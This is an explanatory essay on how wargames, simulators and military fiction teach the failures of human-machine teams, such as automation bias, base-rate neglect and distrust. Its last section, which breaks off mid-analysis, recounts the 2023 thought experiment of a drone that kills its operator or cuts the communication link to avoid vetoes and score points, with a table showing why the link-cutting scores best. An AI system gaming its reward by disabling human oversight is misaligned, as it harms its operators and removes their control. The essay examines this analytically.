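# Simulations, wargames and fiction as ways of teaching how human-machine teams fail

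## What the exercises are and which failures they teach

Armed forces, researchers and writers use stories, simulators and wargames to show how human-machine teams fail. In these teams, one or more people share a task with an AI or other automated system and can accept, change or reject what it proposes.

One such team played a wargame at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025, in a scenario about the army's Pacific command. The players were taking a course for staff officers and used Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran on GPT-4o, a language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to a prompt). Donovan's plan ignored limits on resources. The officers noticed this half an hour into play, but one still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, report that the team delayed the changes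 it needed and nearly lost.

### Five kinds of exercise

In a wargame, people make decisions in an invented conflict and face the consequences. Wargames are one of five kinds of exercise that teach how human-machine teams fail. The five differ in who makes the decisions, who determines the outcome and whether the same exercise can be run twice.

| Kind | Who decides | Who settles the outcome | Can it be repeated? |
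|---|---|---|---|
| Story | The writer, through the characters | The writer | The text stays the same for every reader |
| Thought experiment | The reader, from the writer's premises | Argument | Yes, by anyone who accepts the premises |
| Simulator run | Operators or volunteers | A computer model | Yes, with the same events and a new crew |
| Staff wargame | Officers or students | Umpires, rules or a computer model | Only roughly |
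| Game played by AI systems | Language models | Rules, a program or an umpire | Yes, many times, though the models' answers vary |

Wilcox and Metcalf's article opens with a vignette, a short invented story that presents the reader with one decision. A Lieutenant Colonel Rostova has sixty seconds to authorise fire on what may be a drone swarm over the Baltics. ARGUS, the system recommending it, displays a confidence of 98.7% and has been right all week, and jamming has cut her off from the troops who could go and look. The story ends before she decides, with her cursor over the button. Wilcox and Metcalf chose all these facts, so the scene is good material for discussion but is not evidence of what a real officer would do. Longer stories about future conflict that rest on researched facts are called FICINT ("fictional intelligence") or useful fiction. A thought experiment has premises but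 no characters or scenery. The reader assumes that a machine has a particular goal and particular powers, then reasons out what it would do.

A simulation is a model of a situation that somebody runs, on a computer or with people, to see what happens. In a simulator, real operators use realistic controls. The organisers can give every crew the same events so that they can compare crews. They can also add a planted failure, an error they build into the aid or the scenario for participants to encounter.

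Staff wargames depend heavily on adjudication, which means deciding the results of the players' moves by rules, a computer model or an umpire's judgment. Prussian officers argued over how to do this in the nineteenth century. The rules and tables of their first Kriegsspiel made it slow. The later "free" version relied on the judgment of expert directors, and some players complained that nobody knew how to do that job. In September 2025, Thomas Spahr, Layton Mandle and Mike Stinchfield of the Army War College described a compromise in War Room, the college's online journal. Student teams play through a Chinese invasion of Taiwan over three days. A language model compares their written plans, recommends an outcome and drafts the intelligence reports, while the faculty decide the result of any large battle. Such a game never runs exactly the same way twice, because new players make different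 moves and the umpires make new judgments. Software may reduce these differences. According to Small Wars Journal, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory uses language models to generate and replay scenarios.

Games are easiest to replay when language models play every role. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) gave AI players control of Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) discusses experiments with 21 match-ups between three models. These games include no human-machine teams and are relevant to them only indirectly, through the advice a similar model might give a person.

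### The failures

*Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a National Academies report by a US expert committee, lists four conditions for a person with an AI system to do better than either alone, an advantage people tend to assume. The person must be able to understand and predict the system's behaviour, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions based on what it tells them, and control it in time. (The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objected to the word "team" because he fears that talk of machine teammates misleads users. The committee kept the word, using it to mean mutual dependence without equal authority.) The four conditions are the committee's judgment and are not based on measurement, but most of the failures that exercises are designed to teach occur when one of them is not met.

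Automation bias, the best known of these failures, is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or its silence, instead of checking the available evidence. A commission error is acting on wrong machine advice, as the War College team would have done had it carried out the flawed plan. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no alert, as when an air-defence crew ignores a radio report of incoming aircraft because its own screen shows nothing. Expertise is a weak defence against the bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that it leads otherwise knowledgeable users into obvious mistakes, and one of the paper's three case studies concerns army and navy air defence. Michael Hay, an army research psychologist writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes NASA flight-deck experiments in which an electronic checklist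 weakened crews' habit of catching one another's mistakes. Crews whose electronic checklist gave them wrong cues followed those cues more often than crews with a paper list, and talked less to each other before deciding.

Complacency sets in earlier, when people relax their checks on an automated system further than its actual reliability justifies and so miss contrary evidence. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists falling vigilance after a run of accurate outputs among the ways human-machine teams fail. The Rostova story illustrates this with a junior officer who says that ARGUS was nearly always right in training. The military case that writers cite most is Patriot, the army's highly automated air-defence missile system, whose crews shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who led the army's later work on the vigilance of Patriot operators,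 attributes those losses to a combination of human and machine failures, which is a reason not to blame complacency alone.

Operators can also trust a system too little. A gunner who mutes a drone warning system after three false alarms will miss the fourth alarm, which is real. The goal is calibrated trust, which means relying on a system as much as its reliability in the current situation justifies. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, use the arrival of tanks and aeroplanes to warn that an army can either neglect a useful technology or believe its sellers' exaggerated claims.

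Loss of skill would take months to develop, so a one-day exercise can hardly show it. Soldiers practise with map and compass because satellite navigation may fail, and Hay wants them to rehearse in the same way for wrong or missing AI output. His evidence that heavy reliance on AI wears down critical thinking comes from what he calls preliminary studies in education and cognitive science.

A person who is neither too trusting nor too suspicious of a system can still make mistakes because they are confused about what it is doing. Wilcox and Metcalf report that trials with theatre army staff officers found language models unreliable at computation, reasoning about geography and remembering long exchanges. A planner who assumes that a fluent movement schedule was calculated has misunderstood the tool, however carefully he reads the schedule. The same confusion is more dangerous with weapons.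 *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, points out that the Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot defences can select and engage targets automatically under defined conditions. A watch officer has to know whether those conditions hold at the moment. The CSET version of the Kahn report adds, from its aviation cases, that interfaces contribute to automation bias even in highly trained pilots, and that manufacturers who change a familiar design without explaining the change risk confusing existing users.

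The last failure is blurred responsibility, where it is unclear who answers for the result. Hay gives the example of Habsora, an Israeli system that produces target lists with colour codes for expected collateral damage. A commander who errs by trusting his own judgment may look reckless, while one who errs by following the list can say he used the most advanced tool available. This is an argument about incentives, and Hay names no officer who has used the excuse. ARI instead argues that brittleness and opacity are design faults, which the operator can do little about once the system is in the field. If that is right, an exercise that only teaches the operator to be careful may train the wrong person.

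### Why a better aid can still make a worse pair

Suppose an aid that sorts vehicles into hostile and friendly is right 90 times in 100, an analyst working alone is right 80 times in 100, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 cases, both will be right in 72 (0.9 × 0.8) and both wrong in 2. Only the aid will be right in 18, and only the analyst in 8. The team's result therefore depends on how they settle the 26 cases where they disagree.

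An analyst who always gives way scores 90, the same as the aid alone. One who tosses a coin at each disagreement scores 85, and one who always knew whom to believe would score 98. An analyst who catches six of the aid's eight correctable errors but also rejects six of its eighteen good corrections scores 72 + 6 + 12 = 90, no better than the aid alone. Each justified override adds one to the aid's 90 and each unjustified one subtracts one, so the pair beats the aid only if more than half of the overrides are right. Overrides made at random would be right in only 8 of the 26 disagreements, or 31%.

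Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove the general rule in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* without assuming that the person's mistakes are unrelated to the aid's. If the aid is more accurate than the person, and the final decision follows any answer they agree on, the pair outperforms either one alone exactly when the person's overrides are right more often than wrong.

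They also applied the framework to seven sets of clinical data, in which doctors gave a first answer, saw the machine's and then decided. In one, radiologists reading knee scans were right 76% of the time alone and 77% with advice from a simulated AI, which was right 80% of the time. The radiologists kept their own answer against the AI's advice 440 times, and were right in 202 of those cases (46%) and wrong in 238. They gave up a right answer for wrong advice only 21 times, so distrust caused far more errors than automation bias. Orthopaedists looking for spinal fractures did far better. They kept their own answer against the advice 54 times and were right in 45 of those cases. With the advice they were right 88% of the time, while neither they nor the AI exceeded 79% alone. In the three sets where the doctors were slightly more accurate than the machine, doctors with its advice did better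 than either alone. In the other four, where the machine was more accurate, they did worse than the machine alone.

The rule also matters when buying an aid. If the analyst in the example errs in every case that the aid gets wrong, no override can help and the ceiling drops from 98 to 90. *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* (Ryseff, 2024) illustrates this with roadside bombs. A model that finds badly hidden bombs will score well in tests but add little, since soldiers see those anyway. The team gains more from a model that finds fewer bombs, but only ones that no soldier would notice.

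### What the experiments show on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the fullest count of such results. It pools 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each reported scores for people alone, the AI alone and the two together. It measures effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores; by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The combinations did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever scored higher (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

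The losses occurred in decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). In open-ended creative tasks there was a gain (g = 0.19). That gain could be chance, since it rests on only 34 effect sizes, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Relative ability mattered more. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues cite a set of experiments that found both outcomes with the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate in each task. People classifying pictures of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI's help. People looking for fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with help, so they would have done better to leave the task to the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect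 that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI, which fits the arithmetic above but remains a hypothesis.

Most of the AI systems in those experiments were classifiers that predate today's language models, a limit that *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) stresses. *AutoAnalysis*, an update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), covered only generative AI and gathered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 effect sizes, its confidence interval overlaps with the earlier one, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments, so it is not evidence that teams have got worse. AI agents did the searching, reading and extraction for the update. The three researchers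 checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check.

In the update, teams in which people and AI divided the work did better on both comparisons. This is a correlation across studies, but it is consistent with the 2024 paper's suggestion that the machine should do only the parts at which it is clearly better. The evidence on explanations is less clear. Ryseff argues that explanations from an AI make people defer to it without making the team more accurate. The 2024 analysis found no effect, while the 2026 analysis found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. These findings may be compatible. When the AI is better at the task, a person who defers to it more will score closer to it, and so do better than they would alone, without the team beating the AI.

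How much an army should worry about the negative average depends on whether it could leave the work to software alone. Vaccaro and colleagues grant that the comparison with people alone is the useful one where law or ethics rules out full automation, and US policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In that comparison, the aid helped on average. The stricter comparison applies to tasks such as sorting imagery or checking supply figures, which nothing forbids leaving to software. The experiments tested crowdworkers, students and doctors, among others, and results varied enormously between studies, so neither average predicts how a given headquarters will do.

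### Teaching, exploring and measuring

An exercise may teach its participants, explore what might happen, or measure a system, and people often cite an exercise designed for one of these purposes as though it had served another. A correspondent who watched a War College wargame in 1914 described the teaching purpose when he wrote that the officers played "to profit by the very mistakes made". When the purpose is teaching, organisers are free to change events to suit the lesson. The faculty who run the Taiwan game adjust outcomes so that students have to deal with particular problems, such as recovering a disabled ship. This is good teaching, but it means that nobody should use the game's results to estimate how many ships would be lost. Similarly, when organisers plant failures in a simulator, they choose how often the aid errs, so its error rate there is not evidence of how often it errs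 in service.

Exercises used for exploration can rest on weaker evidence. The Rostova vignette only needs to be plausible enough to make a staff think about who would confirm a target if the radios went down. The July 2025 game both taught its players and produced some evidence, showing that an officer can defer to a machine after seeing its mistake. A single team cannot show how common that is, and Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal.

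*Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) describes a test early in 2026 in which three faculty panels gave four commercial AI systems the oral examination that the college's senior officers take at the end of their studies. All four passed, and one did significantly better than the rest. The test is part of a pilot project called MilBench, which gives each model the same standard task so that the scores are comparable. It tests the systems by themselves, so it doesn't measure whether an officer working with the same model would notice its wrong answers, which is what the arithmetic of the 26 disagreements depends on.

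Three terms describe how far a result reaches.

Internal validity is the degree to which an exercise supports a claim about cause and effect within that exercise. A simulator study that randomly assigns crews to use a paper or an electronic checklist can have high internal validity, while a single wargame with no comparison group has very little.

External validity is how well a result holds for other people, systems and conditions, especially those found in real use. Hay doubts that findings from civilian studies will automatically apply to soldiers who are exhausted and in danger, with limited communications.

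Transfer of training is the extent to which learning from an exercise changes behaviour in the real task. An officer shows it by checking a live recommendation he would once have accepted without question, rather than by getting a high mark at the end of the course.

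## Stories written to teach officers about AI

The model for teaching soldiers through fiction is *The Defence of Duffer's Drift*, a short book by the British army engineer Ernest Swinton, published in 1904 and reprinted by an American infantry journal in 1905. In it, Lieutenant Backsight Forethought has fifty men and orders to hold a ford in South Africa during the Boer War. He dreams the task six times in one night. Each time he has forgotten the ground but remembers the lessons of his earlier defeats, and by the last dream he has 22 lessons. *Online Book* (Small Wars Journal, 2017) recommends the story to modern professional soldiers "without qualification".

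| Dream | What the lieutenant does | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Camps beside the ford, leaves the digging until morning and lets friendly farmers look round | A farmer guides the enemy in before dawn; 10 killed, 21 wounded |
| 2 | Digs a shallow trench round the same camp and keeps the farmers out | Riflemen in the bushes fire from all sides; 24 killed, 6 wounded |
| 3 | Moves to open ground 700 to 800 yards back and detains the local men | The women report him, and shrapnel hits the shallow trench |
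| 4 | Uses the same ground, with a deep, narrow trench, and detains everyone | Shrapnel wounds two men, but riflemen get behind the trench; 25 killed, 17 wounded |
| 5 | Hides his trenches among huts on a hilltop | He surprises the enemy, but cannot fire on the ground just past the ford, and they cross at night |
| 6 | Hides his men in the river banks | He holds the ford until relief comes; 11 killed, 15 wounded |

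Readers can't tell from a single story about a defeat which decision caused it. Swinton keeps the task, the ground and the number of men the same in each dream, so readers can compare one set of decisions with another. In the third dream, enemy scouts stop and confer on their way to a farm, where the women then tell them about the British. The lieutenant blames the women, though he can't explain why the scouts had already stopped. A reader who had only this dream would wrongly blame them too. In the fourth dream he also detains the women, but the scouts still stop. He sees why only as a prisoner, when he looks back from the enemy's side and his trench shows as a brownish-red streak across the yellow grass.

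Swinton usually changes several decisions at once, which an experimenter would avoid. Between the second and third dreams the lieutenant moves his position, thickens his parapet and starts taking prisoners, so readers can't tell how much each change contributed. Changing one decision at a time would give clearer lessons but take far more than six dreams. The case for repetition also rests on logic, and the book can't show whether officers remember more from six defeats than from one.

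### FICINT and its rules

August Cole, a former defence reporter, and Peter Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America, coined the term FICINT. In *Thinking The Unthinkable With Useful Fiction* (Cole and Singer, 2020), they define it as the deliberate combination of narrative with real-world research. The name imitates HUMINT and SIGINT, the military abbreviations for intelligence from human sources and from signals.

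Cole and Singer's rules are meant to separate these stories from science fiction. Every technology must already exist or be in development, and the story must be set in the real world, no more than a generation or two ahead. The characters act as people in their jobs would, and their plans go wrong. The writer researches the story as if it were non-fiction, interviews specialists and lists the sources. It must also work as a story, with a capable opponent and characters the reader wants to follow. Cole and Singer recall somebody who wanted to write a novel like theirs about US health policy but had no plot or characters in mind, and the project went no further.

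*Ghost Fleet* (2015), a novel by P. W. Singer and August Cole about a war between the United States and an alliance of China and Russia, has research endnotes. Singer and Cole tell of an admiral who yawned in a meeting of the Joint Chiefs of Staff because the book had kept him up. One of its worst scenarios involved his own programme, and an endnote showed that they had not simply imagined it. They say this eventually led to an investigation to fix the weakness. If so, the endnote gave the admiral a reason to believe a scenario that the story had got him to read.

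*Burn-In* (2020), Cole and Singer's second novel, is about AI and robots in American life. An FBI agent wears augmented-reality glasses that draw on face-recognition cameras, but the agent's network connects badly with the Washington police's older equipment because the two agencies have separate budgets and purchasing systems. The failure lies between two organisations rather than with the user or the algorithm, so an officer trained to watch for automation bias might not look there. Cole and Singer say they give a citation for every mention of AI and robotics in the book. Those citations can show that such glasses and cameras exist, but in predicting that the two networks would connect badly, Cole and Singer are relying on their own judgment about government, however plausible.

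Armed forces commission a good deal of this work. The British Army commissioned Cole's *Automated Valor*, which shows land warfare twenty years ahead from the viewpoint of a 24-year-old driving an infantry vehicle under attack. The US Army has paid for graphic novellas about cyberwar. The US Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which feared that nobody would act on its 182-page report, opened it with a short story about a congressional staffer after a cyberattack on Washington. According to Hal Wilson, writing for the Center for International Maritime Security, the French defence innovation agency has hired science-fiction authors to identify threats. Singer's list of *Useful Fiction* pieces includes one for US Special Operations Command dated June 2026. In February, the defence news site Defense One (2026) gave him and Cole a monthly fiction column.

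Cole and Singer also sell this service through their company, Useful Fiction, which offers commissioned scenarios, workshops, illustrations and briefings. It names the US armed services and NATO among its clients. On its website, the company calls story "the most effective tool for changing institutional culture" but cites no study. They may be right, but a headquarters deciding whether to pay for a story should look for independent evidence.

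### A minute with ARGUS

Wilcox and Metcalf's article opens with a vignette in which ARGUS urges Lieutenant Colonel Rostova to fire on an apparent drone swarm. The vignette is much shorter than a novel, but nearly every detail in it represents a way that a human-machine team can fail.

In the week before the alert, ARGUS predicted cyberattacks on the American power grid and guided destroyers towards drones launched from submarines. Wilcox and Metcalf write that this run of successes feeds Rostova's automation bias. But those successes came from defending North America, and she has to judge an alert over Europe, with the sector jammed. The junior officer who reassures her cites training events, which are even less like the case in front of her. The narrator remarks that nothing like this has happened before, so she has no record against which to calibrate her trust.

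A week may also be too short to reveal a weakness. The story doesn't give the number of alerts ARGUS got right. If there were twenty and errors were independent, a system that got 5% of alerts wrong on average would have had a 36% chance of a perfect week (0.95²⁰).

The jamming cuts off her only independent check, a soldier on the ground, just when she needs it. ARGUS reports that it needs no human verification and that delay increases the risk to NATO forces by 42% a minute. The figure is useless without a starting point, since 42% more than a tiny risk is still tiny. The screen also leaves out the risk of firing on something harmless or starting a war. An officer can learn from this to ask what a display omits.

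Then a second system, ODIN, reports a larger swarm heading for airbases in Romania. If both systems use the same data, one fault could produce both alerts, yet the second feels like confirmation of the first. A third system, DELPHI, fills Rostova's screen with strike orders that she never requested, along with a draft notification under Article 5, NATO's mutual-defence clause. She now has a finished plan for each threat and no alternatives, so agreeing is much less work than thinking of something else. The countdown also leaves her no time to resist anchoring, the pull of a first proposal on later judgment. Wilcox and Metcalf report the same effect from their wargames.

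Rostova suspects that the drones are a deliberate probe to make NATO fire first. If she is right, the drones are real and ARGUS has identified them correctly, but firing is still a mistake. This is the vignette's best lesson, and it is easy to miss. ARGUS reports that it has confirmed "hostile intent" from a flight path and an electronic signature. Those are evidence of what the objects are and where they are going, but much weaker evidence of what the other side hopes she will do.

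The story leaves out a lot that a real command post would have. It has no rules of engagement or legal adviser, and nobody asks whether a lieutenant colonel may take this decision. Rostova never consults another radar or considers a step between firing and waiting, such as putting air-defence crews on alert. The story gives no record of ARGUS's false alarms and doesn't say who set the countdown or what happens when it reaches zero. These omissions keep the scene tense, but they remove most of the safeguards an army would rely on, so the scene can't show whether those safeguards would work.

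The vignette stops with thirty seconds left, so a class can argue about what Rostova should do. But its last sentence calls her a firewall that is about to break, which shows readers what Wilcox and Metcalf expect of her. An instructor could cut that sentence and borrow Swinton's method, running the same minute again with the radio working, then with ARGUS's false-alarm record on the screen, then with no countdown. The class would see which of these facts changed their minds. In at least one version, ARGUS should be right and people should die because of the delay. Otherwise students may just learn to distrust machines, and the radiologists reading knee scans in the earlier example made far more errors by distrusting the machine than by deferring to it.

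### What an alert is worth

Most readers will take ARGUS's 98.7% as the probability that the swarm is hostile. The vignette never defines the figure, and it might be the system's accuracy in classifying objects. The two measures differ greatly when real threats are rare.

Suppose that 1 track in 1,000 is hostile (a track is an object that the sensors are following). Suppose also that ARGUS flags 98.7% of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 1.3% of the others. These are assumptions chosen for the arithmetic, since the story gives no such rates. Out of 100,000 tracks, 100 are hostile and ARGUS flags about 99 of them. It also flags 1.3% of the 99,900 harmless tracks, or about 1,299. That makes roughly 1,398 alerts, of which 99 are right, or 7%. As a formula:

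P(hostile, given an alert) = (0.987 × 0.001) ÷ (0.987 × 0.001 + 0.013 × 0.999) ≈ 0.07

An officer who read the 98.7% as the chance that an alert was right would overestimate that chance by a factor of fourteen. This error comes from neglecting the base rate, which is the share of tracks that are hostile.

The answer changes quickly with the base rate. With these error rates, an alert is right 43% of the time if 1 track in 100 is hostile, and 89% of the time if 1 in 10 is. An alert is more likely right than wrong only when more than 13 tracks in 1,000 are hostile, which could well be true of the Baltics two weeks into a crisis. The arithmetic therefore doesn't prove that Rostova should hold fire, but it gives her a reason to ask how many of the objects that looked like this one have turned out to be hostile.

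It also shows what she lost because of the jamming. If a second source, independent of the first and with the same error rates, had also reported the track as hostile, the probability that it was hostile would have risen from 7% to 85%. A second source that only repeated the first one's data would have left the probability at 7%. The soldier on the ground would therefore have been far more useful to her than another system fed by the same sensors.

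ARGUS's designers might already have allowed for the base rate, so that 98.7% is the probability that the swarm is hostile. The system would then have to be remarkably accurate. With 1 hostile track in 1,000 and the same detection rate, it could wrongly flag only about 13 harmless tracks in a million. Its figure would also be reliable only while the assumed base rate held, and that rate is likely to change at the start of a crisis.

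Fiction is poorly suited to teaching base rates, because a scene has room for only one alert and a base rate describes thousands of tracks, most of them too uneventful to write about. An instructor who uses the vignette has to teach the arithmetic separately.

### Do the stories work?

The case for fiction is largely that it holds readers' attention. Cole and Singer argue that a character can guide readers through unfamiliar technology, that people act on emotion as well as understanding, and that they finish and recommend novels when they would put down a white paper. Wilson notes that their novel *Ghost Fleet* went onto the reading lists of the head of the Royal Air Force and the US Navy's Chief of Naval Operations, and Cole and Singer say that more than 75 organisations invited them to brief. *The Imagined Intelligence Seducing the Military*, in New Lines Magazine, reports that they have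 also claimed the book prompted three government investigations and gave its name to a $3.6 billion programme for unmanned ships. The programme's name shows only that the book was famous, but the investigations would be a real effect if they found real weaknesses.

Cole and Singer also cite research by the political scientists J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave. In a passage from their 2017 paper, quoted by the politics blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2018), they propose that people build "synthetic experiences" from fiction, which then affect how they understand the world and behave in politics. They reject the idea that audiences discard the fiction and keep the facts. This supports the claim that stories stay with readers, but it is equally a reason to worry about them, because a reader may later treat an invented event as evidence, as many people did in 2023 with the story of a drone that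 killed its operator. An officer may remember ARGUS pressing for a doubtful strike, but the story is not evidence of how often real systems do that.

Teaching through stories is dangerous because the author chooses the outcome. Near the end of Swinton's sixth dream, the lieutenant fears that his men won't survive another night, but the relief column arrives that afternoon. If Swinton had brought it a day later, the river bed defence might have failed like the previous five, and readers would have drawn the opposite lesson from it.

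Mark Jacobsen, a US Air Force colonel, finds similar rescues in three recent novels about a war between the United States and China, including *Ghost Fleet*. He values such books for stretching the imagination, but in *The Uses and Limits of Speculative Fiction* (2023) he complains that cyber weapons and autonomous systems in all three have a magical quality that he calls deeply misleading. This is a serious fault in a book meant to teach officers about machines, because readers can't learn how a system fails from a story in which it always works. The rule against vaporware doesn't prevent this fault, since a technology can exist and still perform far worse than it does in the novel.

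Jacobsen also warns that fiction contains hidden assumptions, which readers should examine as they would those of a non-fiction book. For example, one of the 22 lessons in Duffer's Drift is that the officer should make local African villagers dig his trenches and keep them under guard. Swinton offers it in the same joking tone as his advice on sentries, and a reader who trusts him on trenches may not question it.

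The jamming, the second swarm and the ready-made orders each make Rostova's minute more convincing but the whole scene less probable. Judging a combination of events more likely than one of those events alone is a mistake that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy. It is always a mistake, because the combination can't happen unless that one event does. If a scene needs five events, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have occurred, all five will happen only 33% of the time. Cole and Singer's rules make this harder to notice, because a reader who sees a source for every device may feel that the sources support the plot too. An instructor can limit the damage by telling the class which details the lesson needs. Rostova's lesson about independent checks, for example, depends on the broken radio but not on the Romanian swarm.

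Experiments on fiction have had mixed results. In 2018 Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published a survey experiment on science fiction and attitudes to autonomous weapons, which they summarised for Good Authority, a political science site. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half answered before giving their views on the weapons, to bring the films to mind, and half afterwards. Calling the weapons "killer robots" didn't change people's views, and neither did the reminder of the films across the whole sample. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they were asked about the films first.

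The link with heavy viewing is a correlation, and people who already distrust machines may choose such films. The effect of question order is better evidence because the researchers controlled the order. It suggests that reminding people of the stories mainly affects those who know them well. A single vignette in a staff college may therefore have little effect on most of the class. This is a guess, because a survey question about films exposes people to fiction far less than an hour's discussion of one scene does.

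*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports larger effects. In three experiments, dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. Contrary to conventional wisdom, the stories did not reduce people's trust in politics or their belief that they could influence it. So fiction can change minds, but the writer can't assume that readers will draw the intended lesson. Wilcox and Metcalf want officers to check a machine's output. Some readers may conclude instead that they should follow their instincts, since the only reason for caution in the scene is Rostova's gut feeling.

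Anders Engberg-Pedersen, a Danish professor of comparative literature, objects to the politics of FICINT. In a newspaper interview translated in the blog post *The war and the future, fictional or not* (2022), he calls *Ghost Fleet* an awful novel and says it helps to create a picture of a threat, which people can use to argue for more military spending. The blogger compares the novel to *The Battle of Dorking*, a Victorian invasion story whose author, another army engineer, turned to fiction after his letters and articles about the state of Britain's forces had failed to impress the public. The objection is a reason to ask who paid for a story and what they wanted readers to support, though it doesn't show that any particular threat is false. Although the threat in Rostova's story comes partly from her own side's software, the objection applies there too, because Wilcox and Metcalf use her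 to introduce an argument against handing staff work to AI agents.

In *The Best of All Possible Wars* (2023), Engberg-Pedersen extends the criticism to wargames and simulators, which he thinks encourage armies to treat the future as something they can design and rehearse. He recalls that Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist, was tempted to describe war as an art but held back because an enemy, unlike a sculptor's clay, thinks and acts. But writers control the enemies in their stories, including Swinton's Boers, who attack wherever the next lesson requires, and whoever is behind the drones in Rostova's story.

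None of these experiments tested officers or measured how well anyone worked with a machine after reading a story. Cole and Singer cite no controlled test of fiction in military education, though they had every reason to. Such a test would not be hard to design. Researchers could randomly assign officers to read either the Rostova vignette or a plain briefing with the same facts. Some weeks later, all the officers would work with an aid that was usually right but contained planted failures. The researchers would count how often each group accepted wrong advice and how often it rejected right advice. They would need both counts because a story that merely frightened its readers would lower the first and raise the second.

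## The 2023 story of the drone that killed its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told an audience in London about a thought experiment in which a drone learned to kill the person supervising it. The air force had run no such test, even on a computer, but Hamilton described it as a simulator run, and news outlets reported it that way for about a day.

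### From the talk to the correction

Hamilton spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit on future combat aircraft on 23 and 24 May. He had helped to develop software that takes control of an F-16 to stop it hitting the ground, and he was working on flight tests of F-16s that can dogfight without a pilot. Robinson and Bridgewater gave his talk a few paragraphs in their very long report for the society, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*. In the heading, they asked whether Skynet, the murderous computer network in the Terminator films, had already arrived.

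They described "one simulated test" in which a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, while a human gave the final go or no-go. The drone earned points for destroying sites, so each no-go kept it from earning points. They quoted Hamilton as saying, "It killed the operator because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective." He said the trainers then took points away for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

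A reader of the report had little reason to doubt this. Hamilton was in charge of such tests, and the quotation begins "We were training it in simulation". Elsewhere in the report, Robinson and Bridgewater describe a real research project in which an AI plays a commercial wargame thousands or even millions of times.

The press picked up the story on Thursday 1 June. Channel 4 lists the early headlines, including one from Vice that began "AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue" and drew tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours. Vice, Insider and Fox News all told readers that this was a simulation, accurately repeating a mistake in the society's account.

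The next day Ann Stefanek, an air force spokesperson, denied that the service had conducted any such simulations. Business Insider's corrected report, *Air Force colonel backtracks over his warning about how AI could go rogue* (2023), quotes her view that the colonel's comments had been "taken out of context and were meant to be anecdotal". The society added a correction the same day, in which Hamilton admits that he "mis-spoke" and calls the story a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A "Thought Experiment"* reproduces most of the correction.

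These two explanations don't fit together well. "We were training it in simulation" is false in any context, so Hamilton's account of the error is more convincing than the spokesperson's.

The War Zone also wondered whether a press office at headquarters would know about an obscure computer test at Eglin, the Florida base where Hamilton worked. That is a fair reason to doubt Stefanek's denial, but much less so Hamilton's, since he commanded an operations group there. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) sensibly concludes that there was no evidence for the claim once its only source had withdrawn it, though the fact-checkers could not verify what simulations the air force had run. They also couldn't find out who had devised the thought experiment. It resembles one that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003, about a machine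 whose only goal is to make paperclips and which removes anyone who gets in its way.

### The argument as arithmetic

Hamilton told the society that the air force had never run the experiment, and that it could tell without one that this was a "plausible outcome". He is right about part of the argument, because that part is only a comparison of scores.

Suppose there are ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator will veto strikes on three of them. The drone can obey, or it can prevent the vetoes by killing the operator or cutting the communication link before the first decision.

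| Scoring rule | Obey | Kill the operator | Cut the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points for each site destroyed | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| The same, minus 50 for killing the operator | 70 | 50 | 100 |
| 10 points for each approved site destroyed | 70 | 0 | 0 |

Under the first rule, the operator's judgment lowers the drone's score by 30 points. The 50-point penalty makes killing the operator a bad choice, but the drone can still earn 100 points by cutting the link, which is what it does in the second half of Hamilton's story.

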